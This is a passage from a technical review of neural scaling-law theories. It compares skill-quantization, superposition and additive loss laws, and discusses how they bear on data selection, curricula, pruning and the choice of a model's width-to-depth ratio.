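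Chen and colleagues also measured how the final loss depends on width. For α = 0.1, b = 0 and widths from 32 to 512, the exponent was 1.30 ± 0.01. They say this agrees with an inverse width law, but that law has an exponent of 1, and the difference is 30 times the stated error. One possible reason is that the widest student had half as many dimensions as there were features. The lower bound on the mean squared overlap of n vectors in m dimensions is $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$, which falls faster than 1/m near m = n. Between widths of 32 and 512, the bound falls by a factor of 31, equivalent to an exponent of 1.24.

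This would explain most of the difference if the student's trainable matrix compensates for some of the overlap between the random directions. Such compensation is plausible but untested. The width measurement used only one setting of the data, so it can't show whether the width exponent depends on feature frequencies.

### A width law that follows word frequencies

In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about width. Their model predicts the next word from the current one. Each of V words has a fixed random embedding with m entries, and a trainable linear layer maps it to a score for every possible next word. They assume this layer has been trained to the minimum squared error, so only width and sampling noise limit the model. They measure how much the model's loss exceeds that of a full table of word pairs, as a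 fraction of the improvement the full table would bring.

With plenty of data, the excess depends on a cut-off frequency ν, which the width determines through

$$m = \sum_{k=1}^{V} \frac{p_k}{p_k + \nu}$$

The model loses a fraction ν/(p_k + ν) of what it could predict after word k. For words much more common than ν, the loss is close to zero, and for much rarer words it is nearly total. A wider model has a lower cut-off. The total excess is proportional to

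$$\sum_{k=1}^{V} \frac{p_k\,\nu}{p_k+\nu} = m\nu$$

This is a smoothed version of the sum over unlearned quanta, and the result depends on how fast word frequencies fall:

- If they fall faster than 1/k (α > 0), the excess is proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$.
- If they fall exactly as 1/k (α = 0), it is proportional to ln(V/m)/ln V as long as m is much smaller than V.
- If they fall more slowly (α < 0), extra width brings almost no benefit until m is a substantial fraction of V.

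The first two results match those for ideal weak superposition. Enoch and Dohmatob measured how frequency falls with rank in two collections of English text and got exponents of 0.935 and 0.944, so α is about −0.06. For 50,000 words at α = 0, the numerical solution of the equation shows that widening the model from 512 to 4,096 dimensions would cut the excess by about 40%, compared with 87.5% under a 1/m law. Enoch and Dohmatob suggest that the cases α = 0 and α < 0 fit the laws of Kaplan and colleagues better, but neither case is a power law in width.

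Their experiments on real text agree closely with the formulas. But the experiments use the same simplified model, so they confirm the mathematics and the assumptions about word frequencies without showing that a transformer behaves this way.

The fixed random embeddings can't fully explain the difference from Liu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also used fixed random embeddings and squared error, but they measured a width exponent of 1.30 at α = 0.1, where the bigram formula gives 0.1. The most important remaining difference is the read-out. The bigram model's read-out is linear, so it has no ReLU or bias to remove false readings, and the best it can do is use its m dimensions mainly for frequent words.

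Fixing the embeddings probably still matters for real text. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are followed by similar words, and a network that learned its embeddings could give them similar directions, whereas random embeddings give every word a direction unrelated to the others. Enoch and Dohmatob leave learned embeddings to future work.

In their bigram experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues trained a network on almost the same task. They used web text and the same vocabulary size, but with learned embeddings, a softmax and cross-entropy. The loss followed the clearest power laws in their study, with a parameter exponent of 0.98. So one model has a logarithmic width law and another has a power law on similar word-pair statistics. This is good evidence that the network helps determine the form of the scaling law, although the two studies measured loss differently.

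### The skill model's prediction for published exponents

The quantization model predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1) for a parameter exponent of α, so published exponents can test it without new training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a parameter exponent of 0.34, which gives a predicted data exponent of 0.34/1.34 = 0.25, and they measured 0.28.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
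|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Refit of Hoffmann's runs | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Farseer runs | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, 2 layers, standard settings | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| The same, 4 layers | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, 2 layers, maximal update | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
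| The same, 4 layers | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The measured data exponent is above the prediction in all eight rows, though some of the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, the rows aren't independent, and the 2020 fit had no loss floor. In five of the rows, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, which is impossible in the simplest version of the theory for any positive α. The refit gives a data exponent of 0.37 ± 0.02, more than five standard errors above the predicted 0.26.

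This failure does not necessarily refute the theory, because the relation assumes that every quantum takes the same number of parameters. If the number of quanta a network can hold instead grows as $N^{c}$, the parameter exponent becomes cα, while the data exponent is still α/(α+1). A data exponent of 0.37 requires α = 0.58, and a parameter exponent of 0.35 then requires c = 0.6. This value lies between c = 1, where parameters limit the number of quanta, and c ≈ 0.4, where width does. Dependence between skills could also change the exponent for training steps. With such adjustments the theory fits the published values, but it no longer predicts one exponent from the other.

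Liu and Gore's theory fits these numbers better. It requires both exponents to be 1/3, and the refit gives 0.35 and 0.37. Their prediction came after these measurements, so the agreement isn't a blind test. The values from Barkeshli and colleagues' small models also fit the theory no better than they fit the skill model.

### Several exponents from the same runs

The data exponent for the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues has now been put at 0.28, 0.30, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.41. All five values come from the same experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the first. In a replication attempt in 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data for 245 of the runs and obtained 0.37. Barkeshli and colleagues repeated that fit without the five runs with the highest loss and got

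$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{477.8}{N^{0.347}} + \frac{2{,}144}{D^{0.367}}$$

For the Chinchilla model, the original law and the refit predict similar total losses of 1.94 and 1.97 nats, and the parameter term is 0.08 nats in both. But the term for limited data is 0.16 nats in the original law and only 0.07 in the refit. Most of that difference has moved into the floor, which was 1.69 nats in the original law.

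Because the runs cover a limited range, a change in the floor can compensate for a change in the exponent. Between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens, a curve with an exponent of 1/3 and a floor 0.03 nats lower can follow the refit's data term to within about 0.002 nats. A curve with an exponent of 0.28 and a floor 0.08 nats lower stays within about 0.006 nats. Both differences are much smaller than the additive law's typical error on these runs, around 0.02 nats, so the data are consistent with an exponent of 1/3 but also with others, such as 0.28.

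The small statistical errors on each exponent are therefore misleading. They measure how precisely a formula fits one selection of runs, but the same kind of fit gives 0.30 for one selection and 0.34 for another.

The average of 0.41 comes from a different kind of fit, in which Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, with its own floor and exponent. Apart from a few outliers, the data exponents ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. The mean squared error was about a sixth of that for the additive law, though partly because the separate fits have many more adjustable constants. If the variation is real, there is no single data exponent to explain.

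The same problem affects the α that Michaud and colleagues estimated from language models. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia data from that study with a floor, the parameter exponent nearly doubled.

### Laws that combine parameters and data

A difference in exponents is hard to measure, but the theories also disagree about how N and D interact. In the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the benefit of more data is the same for every model:

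$$L(N, D_1) - L(N, D_2) = \frac{B}{D_1^{\beta}} - \frac{B}{D_2^{\beta}}$$

with β the data exponent and B its coefficient. N has dropped out. Liu and Gore use an additive law too.

In the quantization model, N and D together determine how many quanta a network learns. If that number is the smaller of the limits that N and D set, a network limited by data gains nothing from more parameters.

In single-pass training, D also fixes the number of steps. At a fixed D, a larger real network still reaches a lower loss, or reaches the same loss in fewer steps. A simple minimum of the data and network limits doesn't predict this. If the data support 500 quanta, a network with room for 1,000 and one with room for 10,000 would both learn 500 and have the same loss. Larger networks must therefore learn faster or need fewer examples per quantum. Barkeshli and colleagues speculate that gradient descent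 finds low-loss solutions more easily as a network grows, but nobody has derived this for the skill model.

A smoother rule avoids the problem. It adds the reciprocals of the two limits, so that the network in the example learns 333 quanta if it has room for 1,000 and 476 if it has room for 10,000. With α = 0.35, the larger network's reducible loss is 12% lower. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a study from June 2026, tests this version, which it credits to a recent essay by Michaud:

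$$L = L_0 + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(\alpha+1)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

U is the number of *unique* training tokens, since the models read the same text many times. The researchers also propose a generalization called SoftQ:

$$L = L_0 + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(\alpha+1)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

The extra constant ρ controls how abruptly the loss passes from one limit to the other. At ρ = 1 the formula is the quanta law, and for very large ρ it becomes the simple minimum.

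They trained five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data. The gap in loss between a small and a large dataset grew with model size, which is incompatible with an additive law.

They then compared four laws. The one they call Muennighoff's extends the additive law by giving repeated data and excess parameters diminishing value. The errors below are root mean squares, in nats. For the held-out test, they fitted each law to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. The last column uses separate experiments by Kim and colleagues.

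| Law | Fitted constants | Error on all 20 points | Error on held-out points | Error on Kim and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff's | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law has the fewest constants, yet its error is about half that of the additive law on the first two tests. This is one of the better results for the skill model, because the law ties the two exponents together and still predicts unseen losses fairly well. SoftQ's further improvement is less clearly a success for the theory, because the skill model doesn't give a value for ρ or explain why the transition should have that shape.

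A coupled law need not involve skills, either. Kaplan and colleagues used one in 2020:

$$L = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the parameter and data exponents, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are constants. Apart from the floor, SoftQ has exactly this form if ρ = α + 1, $\alpha_N$ = α and $\alpha_D$ = α/(α+1). The comparison did not include the 2020 law with a floor, or a version of SoftQ with two independent exponents. It therefore supports coupling between N and D much more strongly than it supports the relation between their exponents.

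The fitted constants are another reason for caution. For an unlimited model size, the SoftQ fit has a data exponent of 0.125, which implies an α of only 0.14, and a floor of 0.31 nats. That floor is far below the 1.7 to 1.8 nats estimated from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and differences in text and tokenization are unlikely to explain the gap. The amount of unique data varied only fourfold, so the fit probably again has a floor that is too low, offset by an exponent that is too small. A law can predict losses well within such a range even if its fitted α is wrong.

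The result also applies to training with repeated data, where the number of unique examples is the limit. For single-pass training, the data exponent varied with model size in Barkeshli and colleagues' fits, which is evidence against additivity. On the reconstructed runs, a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D also had almost half the validation error of the additive law.

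A coupled law also implies a different rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. To keep the two terms of the quanta law in balance, D must grow as $N^{\alpha+1}$, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises with model size. With α = 0.35, a model 100 times as large would need 5 times as many tokens per parameter. N should then grow as $C^{0.43}$ and D as $C^{0.57}$, whereas Liu and Gore expect $C^{0.5}$ for both. From the reconstructed runs, Barkeshli and colleagues estimated $C^{0.48}$ for N and $C^{0.50}$ for D, which favours a constant ratio. Their own models with maximal update parameterization gave $C^{0.42}$ and $C^{0.58}$, close to the $C^{0.40}$ and $C^{0.60}$ that the quanta law implies at their parameter exponent of 0.5. An additive law with a larger exponent for parameters than for data would also make D grow faster than N.

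### An experiment that could settle the question

More fits to existing language models are unlikely to settle this question, because the models' loss floors are unknown and nobody can list their features. The most informative experiment would keep the network and its training fixed and change only how unequal the frequencies are. Barkeshli and colleagues already have most of the setup. Their graphs allow a weight for every edge, and one setting controls how steeply the transition probabilities fall. They tried only two values of this setting and left the rest for future work.

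Researchers can also calculate the entropy of random walks exactly, unlike that of text. This gives them the lowest loss an ideal model could reach, so a fit can no longer offset a change in the exponent by adjusting that floor. Limited data or width would still add to the loss in any run, so the experiment would need large models to measure the data exponent and long training to measure the width exponent.

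The most useful range for α is 0.2 to 0.5, where the predictions differ widely. In the quantization model, as α increases across this range, the parameter exponent should rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the data exponent from 0.17 to 0.33. If width limits the number of quanta, the width exponent, rather than the parameter exponent, should rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Under strong superposition, the width exponent should stay near 1 throughout this range and rise only once α exceeds 0.5. Researchers would have to vary width and depth separately, because a fit on N alone can't separate their effects.

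The next-token probabilities would also have to be about as sharp as those in real text, since Liu and Gore's theory doesn't cover flat distributions. The experiment could give each node one or two very likely successors while changing how often the walk visits different nodes. The width exponent could be fixed while the data exponent follows α, and then each side would be right about one resource.

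## What the theories imply for choosing and ordering training data

The skill account has more direct implications for training data than the competing theories do. Common skills keep appearing in natural text long after a network has learned them, so the network learns little from many of its training examples. A developer should therefore be able to speed up training by showing the network fewer examples of common skills and more of rare ones.

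### Resampling 500 skills

Suppose a task consists of 500 skills whose frequencies fall with α = 0.4, as in the parity experiment, and a network learns a skill once it has trained on τ examples that use it. The rarest skill appears in about 1 in 17,400 natural examples, so the network needs about 17,400τ of them to learn every skill. If a developer sampled all the skills equally often, 500τ examples would be enough.

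The table compares four ways of sampling. Its figures are calculated from the model using expected counts, not measured, and they always give the loss on natural data.

| Sampling | Examples needed for the first skill | Reducible loss left after 100τ | Reducible loss left after 500τ | Examples needed for all 500 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 2.9τ | 24% | 13% | 17,400τ |
| Flatter frequencies, proportional to 1/k | 6.8τ | 22% | 8% | 3,400τ |
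| Uniform | 500τ | 100% | 0% | 500τ |
| One skill at a time, most common first | τ | 6% | 0% | 500τ |

After 500τ natural examples, the network has learned only about 39 skills, but these are the most useful ones, so just 13% of the reducible loss remains. With uniform sampling, it learns nothing before 500τ and then every skill at once. A developer limited to 400τ examples would therefore do much better with natural data. Teaching one skill at a time is the best choice for any number of examples, at least in a model that leaves out forgetting.

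The list of skills in real text has no known end, so a developer could not sample them all equally, but making their frequencies more equal would still help. If the sampling frequency of the skill at rank k falls as $k^{-s}$ with s > 1, then D examples include at least τ examples of every skill up to a rank proportional to $D^{1/s}$, and the loss on natural text falls as $D^{-\alpha/s}$. Natural sampling has s = α + 1, which gives the usual exponent of α/(α+1), or 0.29. As s approaches 1, the exponent approaches α, or 0.40. Halving the reducible loss would then take 5.7 times as much data instead of 11.3 times.

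In the skill account, better sampling can raise the data exponent, whereas Liu and Gore would expect it mainly to lower the coefficient. An experiment at a single scale can show that a sampling method helps, but not whether it changed the exponent or the coefficient.

The recommendation also depends on conditions that language models may not meet, such as having enough capacity for every skill. Suppose the network has room for only 100 of the 500 skills. With natural data, it learns the 100 most common ones after about 1,800τ examples, and 6% of the reducible loss remains. Uniform sampling does not favor common skills. If the network learned a random 100 instead, about 80% of the reducible loss on natural text would remain.

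The developer also needs to know which skill each example uses. In the parity task, a control bit identifies the skill. Text has no such labels, and most tokens probably depend on several skills.

Flattening the frequencies might also make the skills harder to learn. Nam and colleagues speculate that networks behave like their solvable model, in which skills don't affect each other's training, because power-law frequencies separate learning into stages. The weights for a common skill change much faster than those for a rare one, so the network finishes one skill before it makes much progress on the next. If so, uniform sampling would make hundreds of skills compete for the same weights at once, and the threshold of τ examples might no longer hold.

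### The Domino model and the role of the optimizer

The case for resampling assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that whether this holds depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They used Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, to train a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. In what they call the Domino effect, the network made little progress on the rare task until it had finished learning the common one, and then learned the rare one quickly. The rare task took about twice as long as the common one, not the ten times as long that the assumption predicts.

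To explain it, they built three models, each simpler than the last. In the Geometry model, every skill is a direction in the space of the network's weights, and the skill improves as the weights move along that direction. The loss is a sum over skills weighted by frequency. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rarer of two skills grew roughly in proportion to 1/p. SignGD, by contrast, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and changes every weight by the same amount. The common skill has the larger gradient, so at first it determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes and the rare skill determines the signs. The steps are as large as before, so the rare skill takes no longer to learn than the common one did. Adam's behaviour was between that of gradient descent and SignGD.

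The Resource model replaces the weights with a single equation per skill. Let $u_i$ be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1. Skills share the available learning capacity in proportion to their gradients:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

Here η is an effective learning rate and $N_0$ is the capacity lost to noise. If $N_0$ is zero, adding up the equations for all n skills gives −η on the right-hand side. The total amount left to learn therefore falls at a constant rate, and learning all n skills takes a time n/η whatever their frequencies, which affect only the order in which the skills are learned.

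The Domino model assumes that each skill is much more common than the next, so the network learns them strictly one after another, each in the same time. After S steps the network has learned a number of skills proportional to S, so the loss falls as $S^{-\alpha}$, compared with $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ in the quantization model. For α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.40 in the Domino model and 0.29 in the quantization model. The exponent in the original parity experiment was about 0.45, which is closer to the Domino model's value.

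The value of resampling depends heavily on how learning time varies with a skill's frequency p. In the 500-skill example, uniform sampling reaches the last skill 35 times as fast as natural sampling if learning time is proportional to 1/p. In the Domino model, resampling gains nothing because the optimizer already has the same effect. The original parity networks had learning times proportional to $p^{-0.81}$. Uniform sampling would then be about 18 times as fast, provided that this relation still held when all the skills were equally rare.

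But the Domino model overstates what an optimizer can do, because it assumes that every skill contributes to every step. A skill that appears less than once per batch contributes nothing to most steps, and taking the sign of the gradient can't restore the missing signal. A better optimizer also doesn't remove the need for τ distinct examples, if such a threshold exists.

Liu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with four settings of Adam, and neither formula held exactly. With the settings that trained best, the exponents for steps and parameters tended to lie between α/(α+1) and α. They also note that the Domino model makes the two exponents equal, which matches the refit of the Chinchilla runs better than the original skill model does. They do not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

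When there are more skills than weights, the directions in the Geometry model have to overlap, and progress on one skill can help or harm another. In a simulation of this case with 1,000 skills and frequencies proportional to 1/k, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.34. The quantization and Domino models both predict an exponent of zero for these frequencies. The simulated exponent matches the one Hoffmann and colleagues measured, which may be a coincidence, but the simulation shows that interference between skills can produce a power law that the frequencies alone would not.

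### Skills that depend on other skills

*Physics of Skill Learning* also tested skills that are not independent, using three equally frequent parities on a string of 32 bits. One covered bits 1 and 2, another covered bits 3 and 4, and the last covered all four. The network began to learn the four-bit parity just after it had mastered both two-bit ones. The researchers then replaced the four-bit parity with one on bits 5 to 8, which also covers four bits but shares none with the other two. Learning it took much longer, so the network had evidently used the two-bit parities to learn the original four-bit one.

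Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a much stronger effect. They wanted to know when a developer can train a specialized model on specialized data alone. Their task had four basic skills, each the parity of its own 4 bits out of 64, and a composite skill, the parity of all 16 of those bits. They trained 40 networks on equal amounts of all five, and 40 on the composite skill only:

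- With all five skills in the data, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million.
- With only the composite skill in the data, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples.

The second group saw five times as many examples of the composite skill and still failed to learn it. To learn the composite parity directly, a network has to find the right 16 bits out of 64, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose them. Each basic parity depends on only 4 bits, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways. Once a network has learned the four basic parities, it only has to combine their values to get the composite one.

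If broad data helps by letting a later layer reuse results from earlier layers, extra layers should help, and they did. Of the 40 networks with one hidden layer, 19 learned the composite skill, and they took much longer than those with two. But 19 is still far more than none, so this reuse can't be the only benefit of broad data.

Examples with no direct bearing on a target skill can therefore be more useful than examples of the skill itself. Prerequisites also complicate the resampling example. If examples of a skill are useless until the network has learned its prerequisites, uniform sampling needs 500τ for each skill in a chain of dependent skills, or 2,500τ for a chain of five. Teaching the skills one at a time, prerequisites first, still needs only 500τ in total, but the developer must also know which skills depend on which.

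Michaud and colleagues describe their task as "fairly contrived", and parity is close to the worst case because partial knowledge doesn't help. The networks in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, however, could often skip the simpler tasks. How often language skills resemble either case is unknown. Michaud and colleagues note that specialized data are enough in many fields. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

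### Skill-It and the search for prerequisites

The best-known attempt to use dependencies between skills, *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), predates these experiments. It takes the idea from education research, where some subjects are easier to learn in a particular order, and cites the quantization model only as related work.

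They define a skill by its data: training on some examples of a skill has to improve the loss on other examples of it. Skill i is a prerequisite of skill j if a model trained on an equal mix of both needs no more data to learn j than a model trained on j alone. Testing every pair gives a graph of dependencies. The resulting algorithm, Skill-It, adjusts the share $w_i$ of training data that comes from each skill as training goes on:

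$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i \exp\Big(\eta \sum_j A_{ij} L_j\Big)$$

followed by rescaling so that the shares add up to 1. $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on skill i helps with skill j, and $L_j$ is the current loss on skill j. A skill gets more data if it helps with things the model is still bad at, and loses its share once they have improved.

Skill-It worked very well on an artificial reasoning task with five known skills. A model had to follow a chain of variables, each defined in terms of another, and the fifth variable required the most steps. The training data contained very different amounts of each skill. Random sampling and two difficulty-based curricula stopped improving on four of the five skills, while Skill-It reached 99.4% accuracy, about 36 points above random sampling. Sampling all the skills equally, as in the 500-skill example, also reduced the loss on all of them, but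 more slowly. These results support the skill account's advice fairly directly when the skills are few and labelled.

The gains on natural text were smaller. To teach a model to write questions in Spanish, Chen and colleagues trained it on equal parts of that task, the same task in English, and question answering in both languages. It had a 4.1% lower loss than a model trained only on writing Spanish questions, although it trained on a quarter as many of them. With Skill-It, the loss was 5.3% lower. When the aim was to learn 23 task categories at once, the loss was 3.2% lower than with random sampling.

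Choosing and ordering data by skill depends on finding the right skills, and the obvious ways of grouping text often failed to do this. For the instruction types in one dataset, 97.4% of the possible dependencies were present, so nearly every type helped every other, and sampling by type lowered the loss by only 0.007. For legal texts grouped by source, only 3.9% were present, so the sources were nearly independent. Even in the five-skill reasoning task, clustering examples by their embeddings recovered the skills with at most 39% accuracy. Clustering by how the loss on each example changed over ten training runs raised this to 61%.

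A dependency in the graph isn't always a logical prerequisite. A model learned to predict the last digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when it was also trained to predict the tens digit, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the tens digit.

The experiment closest to ordinary pretraining used a model with 3 billion parameters that had already seen a trillion tokens. Training it on another 1 billion tokens, in a mixture chosen by Skill-It, raised its test accuracy more than training it on another 3 billion drawn equally from each source. The mixture stayed fixed, so this is evidence about choosing data, not ordering it. Drawing equally from Wikipedia, computer code and general web text is also an easy baseline to beat. Using 2 billion fewer tokens matters little after a trillion, unless the method also works from the start of training.

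### Data pruning

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) tried to beat the power law by discarding training examples, and they worked out a theory before running experiments. The theory, which doesn't involve discrete skills, describes a perceptron (a very simple network that divides inputs into two classes with a flat boundary) learning from labels supplied by another perceptron.

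With random data, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/D because most new examples lie far from the boundary, where the perceptron already gets them right, so each one adds less information than the last. Examples near the boundary are harder and more informative. If a developer keeps only the hardest examples from a large pool, and the fraction kept is constant, the error falls exponentially for a while and then returns to 1/D, so the exponent is unchanged. If the developer instead keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of larger and larger pools, each example kept continues to add a roughly constant amount of information. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, which reduces the training needed.

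The theory also implies that a developer with little data should keep the easiest examples. The skill model implies the same for budgets below 500τ, where common skills are the better choice. Two very different theories lead to the same advice, which suggests that it doesn't depend on whether skills are discrete.

Experiments with image classifiers confirmed both predictions. The best examples to keep depended on the size of the dataset, and on three image collections the error fell faster than a power law when the researchers pruned larger datasets more heavily. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they tested ten ways of scoring how difficult each image was, and most worked poorly. The best let them discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

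Their own theory explains why the savings stop there. A developer never knows the true boundary and has to estimate it with a quickly trained model. If the estimate is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Past that limit, the error follows a power law again. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) goes further, arguing that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains and so cannot beat the power law. The two papers have similar practical implications. Exponential scaling requires a nearly perfect measure of difficulty, and with an ordinary one, pruning is better seen as a way to lower the power law's coefficient.

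Sorscher and colleagues designed a scoring method that needs no labels, hoping that others would use it to prune the huge unlabelled datasets behind large models. Their main experiments were all on images, though. In text, some of the hardest tokens are unpredictable, a difficulty that the perceptron doesn't have.

### Reweighting and curricula in language-model pretraining

Unpredictable tokens seem to have limited the one pretraining experiment here that comes directly from a theory of skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes giving rare skills more weight in the loss. Nobody can list the skills in text, so Liu and colleagues used the loss as a substitute for rarity. In their models, rarer skills have a higher loss at any point in training. They therefore weighted each token's loss by its own value, so a token with a loss of 6 nats gets three times the weight of one with a loss of 2.

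They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 124 million parameters, in runs of 10,000 steps on web text. The weighting lowered the validation loss, and the speed-up was greatest when they used it for only the first 2,000 steps. Using it for longer reduced the benefit and could slow training down. They suspect that the weights increasingly favoured noisy tokens, whose loss stays high however long the model trains. A token can have a high loss because it requires a rare skill or because no skill would help predict it, and the method treats both cases the same way.

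The weighting came from the theory, but the researchers found the 2,000-step limit by trial. The limit somewhat undermines the original reasoning, because networks learn rare skills late in training and should benefit most from the extra weight then. The learning rate was also still warming up during the first 2,000 steps, so the weighting may help for a reason unrelated to rare skills. The researchers acknowledge that emphasizing hard examples was not a new idea. They tested only one small model, so they can't tell whether the exponent changed.

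A more direct way to use the theory is to teach a network the intermediate steps, or units, of a task. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports that a transformer generalized better when its training targets included these units. The task was naming numbers, and the units came from a program that already solves it, but no such program exists for most of what a language model learns.

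Curriculum learning, which presents examples from easy to hard, is much older than theories of scaling. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) ranked pretraining texts by simple measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and compressibility, none of which comes from a theory of scaling. A curriculum that stops early leaves out the hardest texts, so its results may reflect selection as well as order. To separate the two effects, the study took three curricula whose performance had peaked early, shuffled the texts used up to the peak and trained again. The shuffled texts gave better results than a random sample of the full data, and the same texts in curriculum order gave better results still.

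This is good evidence that selection explains part of the benefit, but weaker evidence that order explains another part. The researchers took each ordered run's result at its best point, which gives it an advantage over a run whose result they didn't choose this way. All three curricula also got worse after that point, so in practice a developer would have to know when to stop.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares Pythia models trained in random order with models trained on three curricula based on linguistic measures of difficulty, which also do not come from a theory of scaling. According to a statistical model of the training runs, all four orderings led to the same sequence of learning phases. The curricula changed how long the models spent in each phase and which texts they saw during it. This fits the view that a network largely determines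 its own order of learning, at least for changes in the data as mild as these.

The curricula did make training more stable in the smaller models, where random order produced noisier gradients and larger disturbances late in training. These differences narrowed in larger models. The measurements don't show that the effect on loss followed the same pattern, but if it did, curricula would save the least compute in the largest models, which need the most. The texts also came from many sources, so sorting them by difficulty partly sorted them by source. A model that saw simple texts first may have seen a different mix of web pages, code and scientific papers first, so the results may not be due to difficulty alone.

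## What the theories imply for width, depth and weight decay

Choosing a network's shape should be easier than choosing data by skill, which requires a list of skills that nobody has. Under the theory of fixed exponents, researchers can calculate the best shape from coefficients they can fit. The superposition theory also suggests changing training to keep the network's feature vectors from shrinking.

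### The best ratio of width to depth

In Liu and Gore's combined formula, the best ratio of width to depth is the width coefficient divided by twice the depth coefficient. For the Chinchilla runs, they fitted coefficients of 381 for width and 2.98 for depth, which give a ratio of 64.4 ± 5.8. For the Pythia models, the fitted coefficients were 539 and 7.26, which give a ratio of 37.2 ± 6.7. A network with 64 layers should have a width of about 4,100 by the first estimate and 2,400 by the second.

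This disagreement matters less than it seems, because the loss changes slowly near the optimum. At a fixed number of parameters, making the ratio r times the best one multiplies the width by $r^{1/3}$ and divides the depth by $r^{2/3}$. At the best shape, the width term is twice the depth term, so the part of the loss that depends on shape is multiplied by

$$\frac{2}{3}\,r^{-1/3} + \frac{1}{3}\,r^{2/3}$$

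The table applies this to a best ratio of 64, for a model whose compute is optimally divided between parameters and data. The last column uses the theory's compute exponent of 1/6.

| Width-to-depth ratio | Increase in reducible loss | Extra compute needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.8% | 47% |
| 32 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 64 | 0% | 0% |
| 128 | 2.9% | 19% |
| 180 | 6.8% | 47% |

Liu and Gore estimate that ratios between about 20 and 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5%. Their formula gives slightly more than 5% at those extremes, and reaches 5% at ratios of about 24 and 157. Even a small increase in loss can take a lot of compute to offset, because the compute exponent is so small.

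Developers have little left to gain, though, because they have already found good shapes. Chinchilla, Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer models all cluster near the predicted optimum. Liu and Gore find this unsurprising, since developers probably tried different ratios. Correcting a ratio that is within a factor of 1.5 of the best one could reduce compute by only about 6%.

The formula might be more useful for a new architecture, where developers have no experience to rely on. Combining the earlier equations shows that the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to

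$$c_m^2 \; c_\ell \; c_D^3$$

where the three constants are the coefficients for width, depth and data. Lowering the depth coefficient by 10% would therefore save 10% of the compute, the same change in the width coefficient would save 19%, and in the data coefficient 27%. Nobody yet knows how to predict these coefficients from an architecture, so a developer would have to train a set of small models to estimate them.

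The formula also fits an older result poorly. Kaplan and colleagues found that a 6-layer network with a width-to-depth ratio of 715 had a loss within 3% of that of a 48-layer network. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the width and depth terms add up to 0.59 nats for the shallow network and 0.30 for the deep one, a difference of more than a tenth of the total loss. Liu and Gore suggest that Kaplan and colleagues saw little effect of shape because they tested shapes near the optimum, but a ratio of 715 is far outside the flat region. The two studies used different text and tokenization, and six layers may be too few for a formula meant for deep networks. Even so, very shallow networks seem to do better than the formula predicts.

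### A scan of 152 shapes

In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly compared model shapes, which the Chinchilla runs were not designed to do. They trained 254 much smaller transformers in 152 configurations, at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. At 50 million, the shapes ranged from one layer with a width of 2,000 to 64 layers with a width of 252. The models read text one byte at a time, so their vocabulary had only 256 entries.

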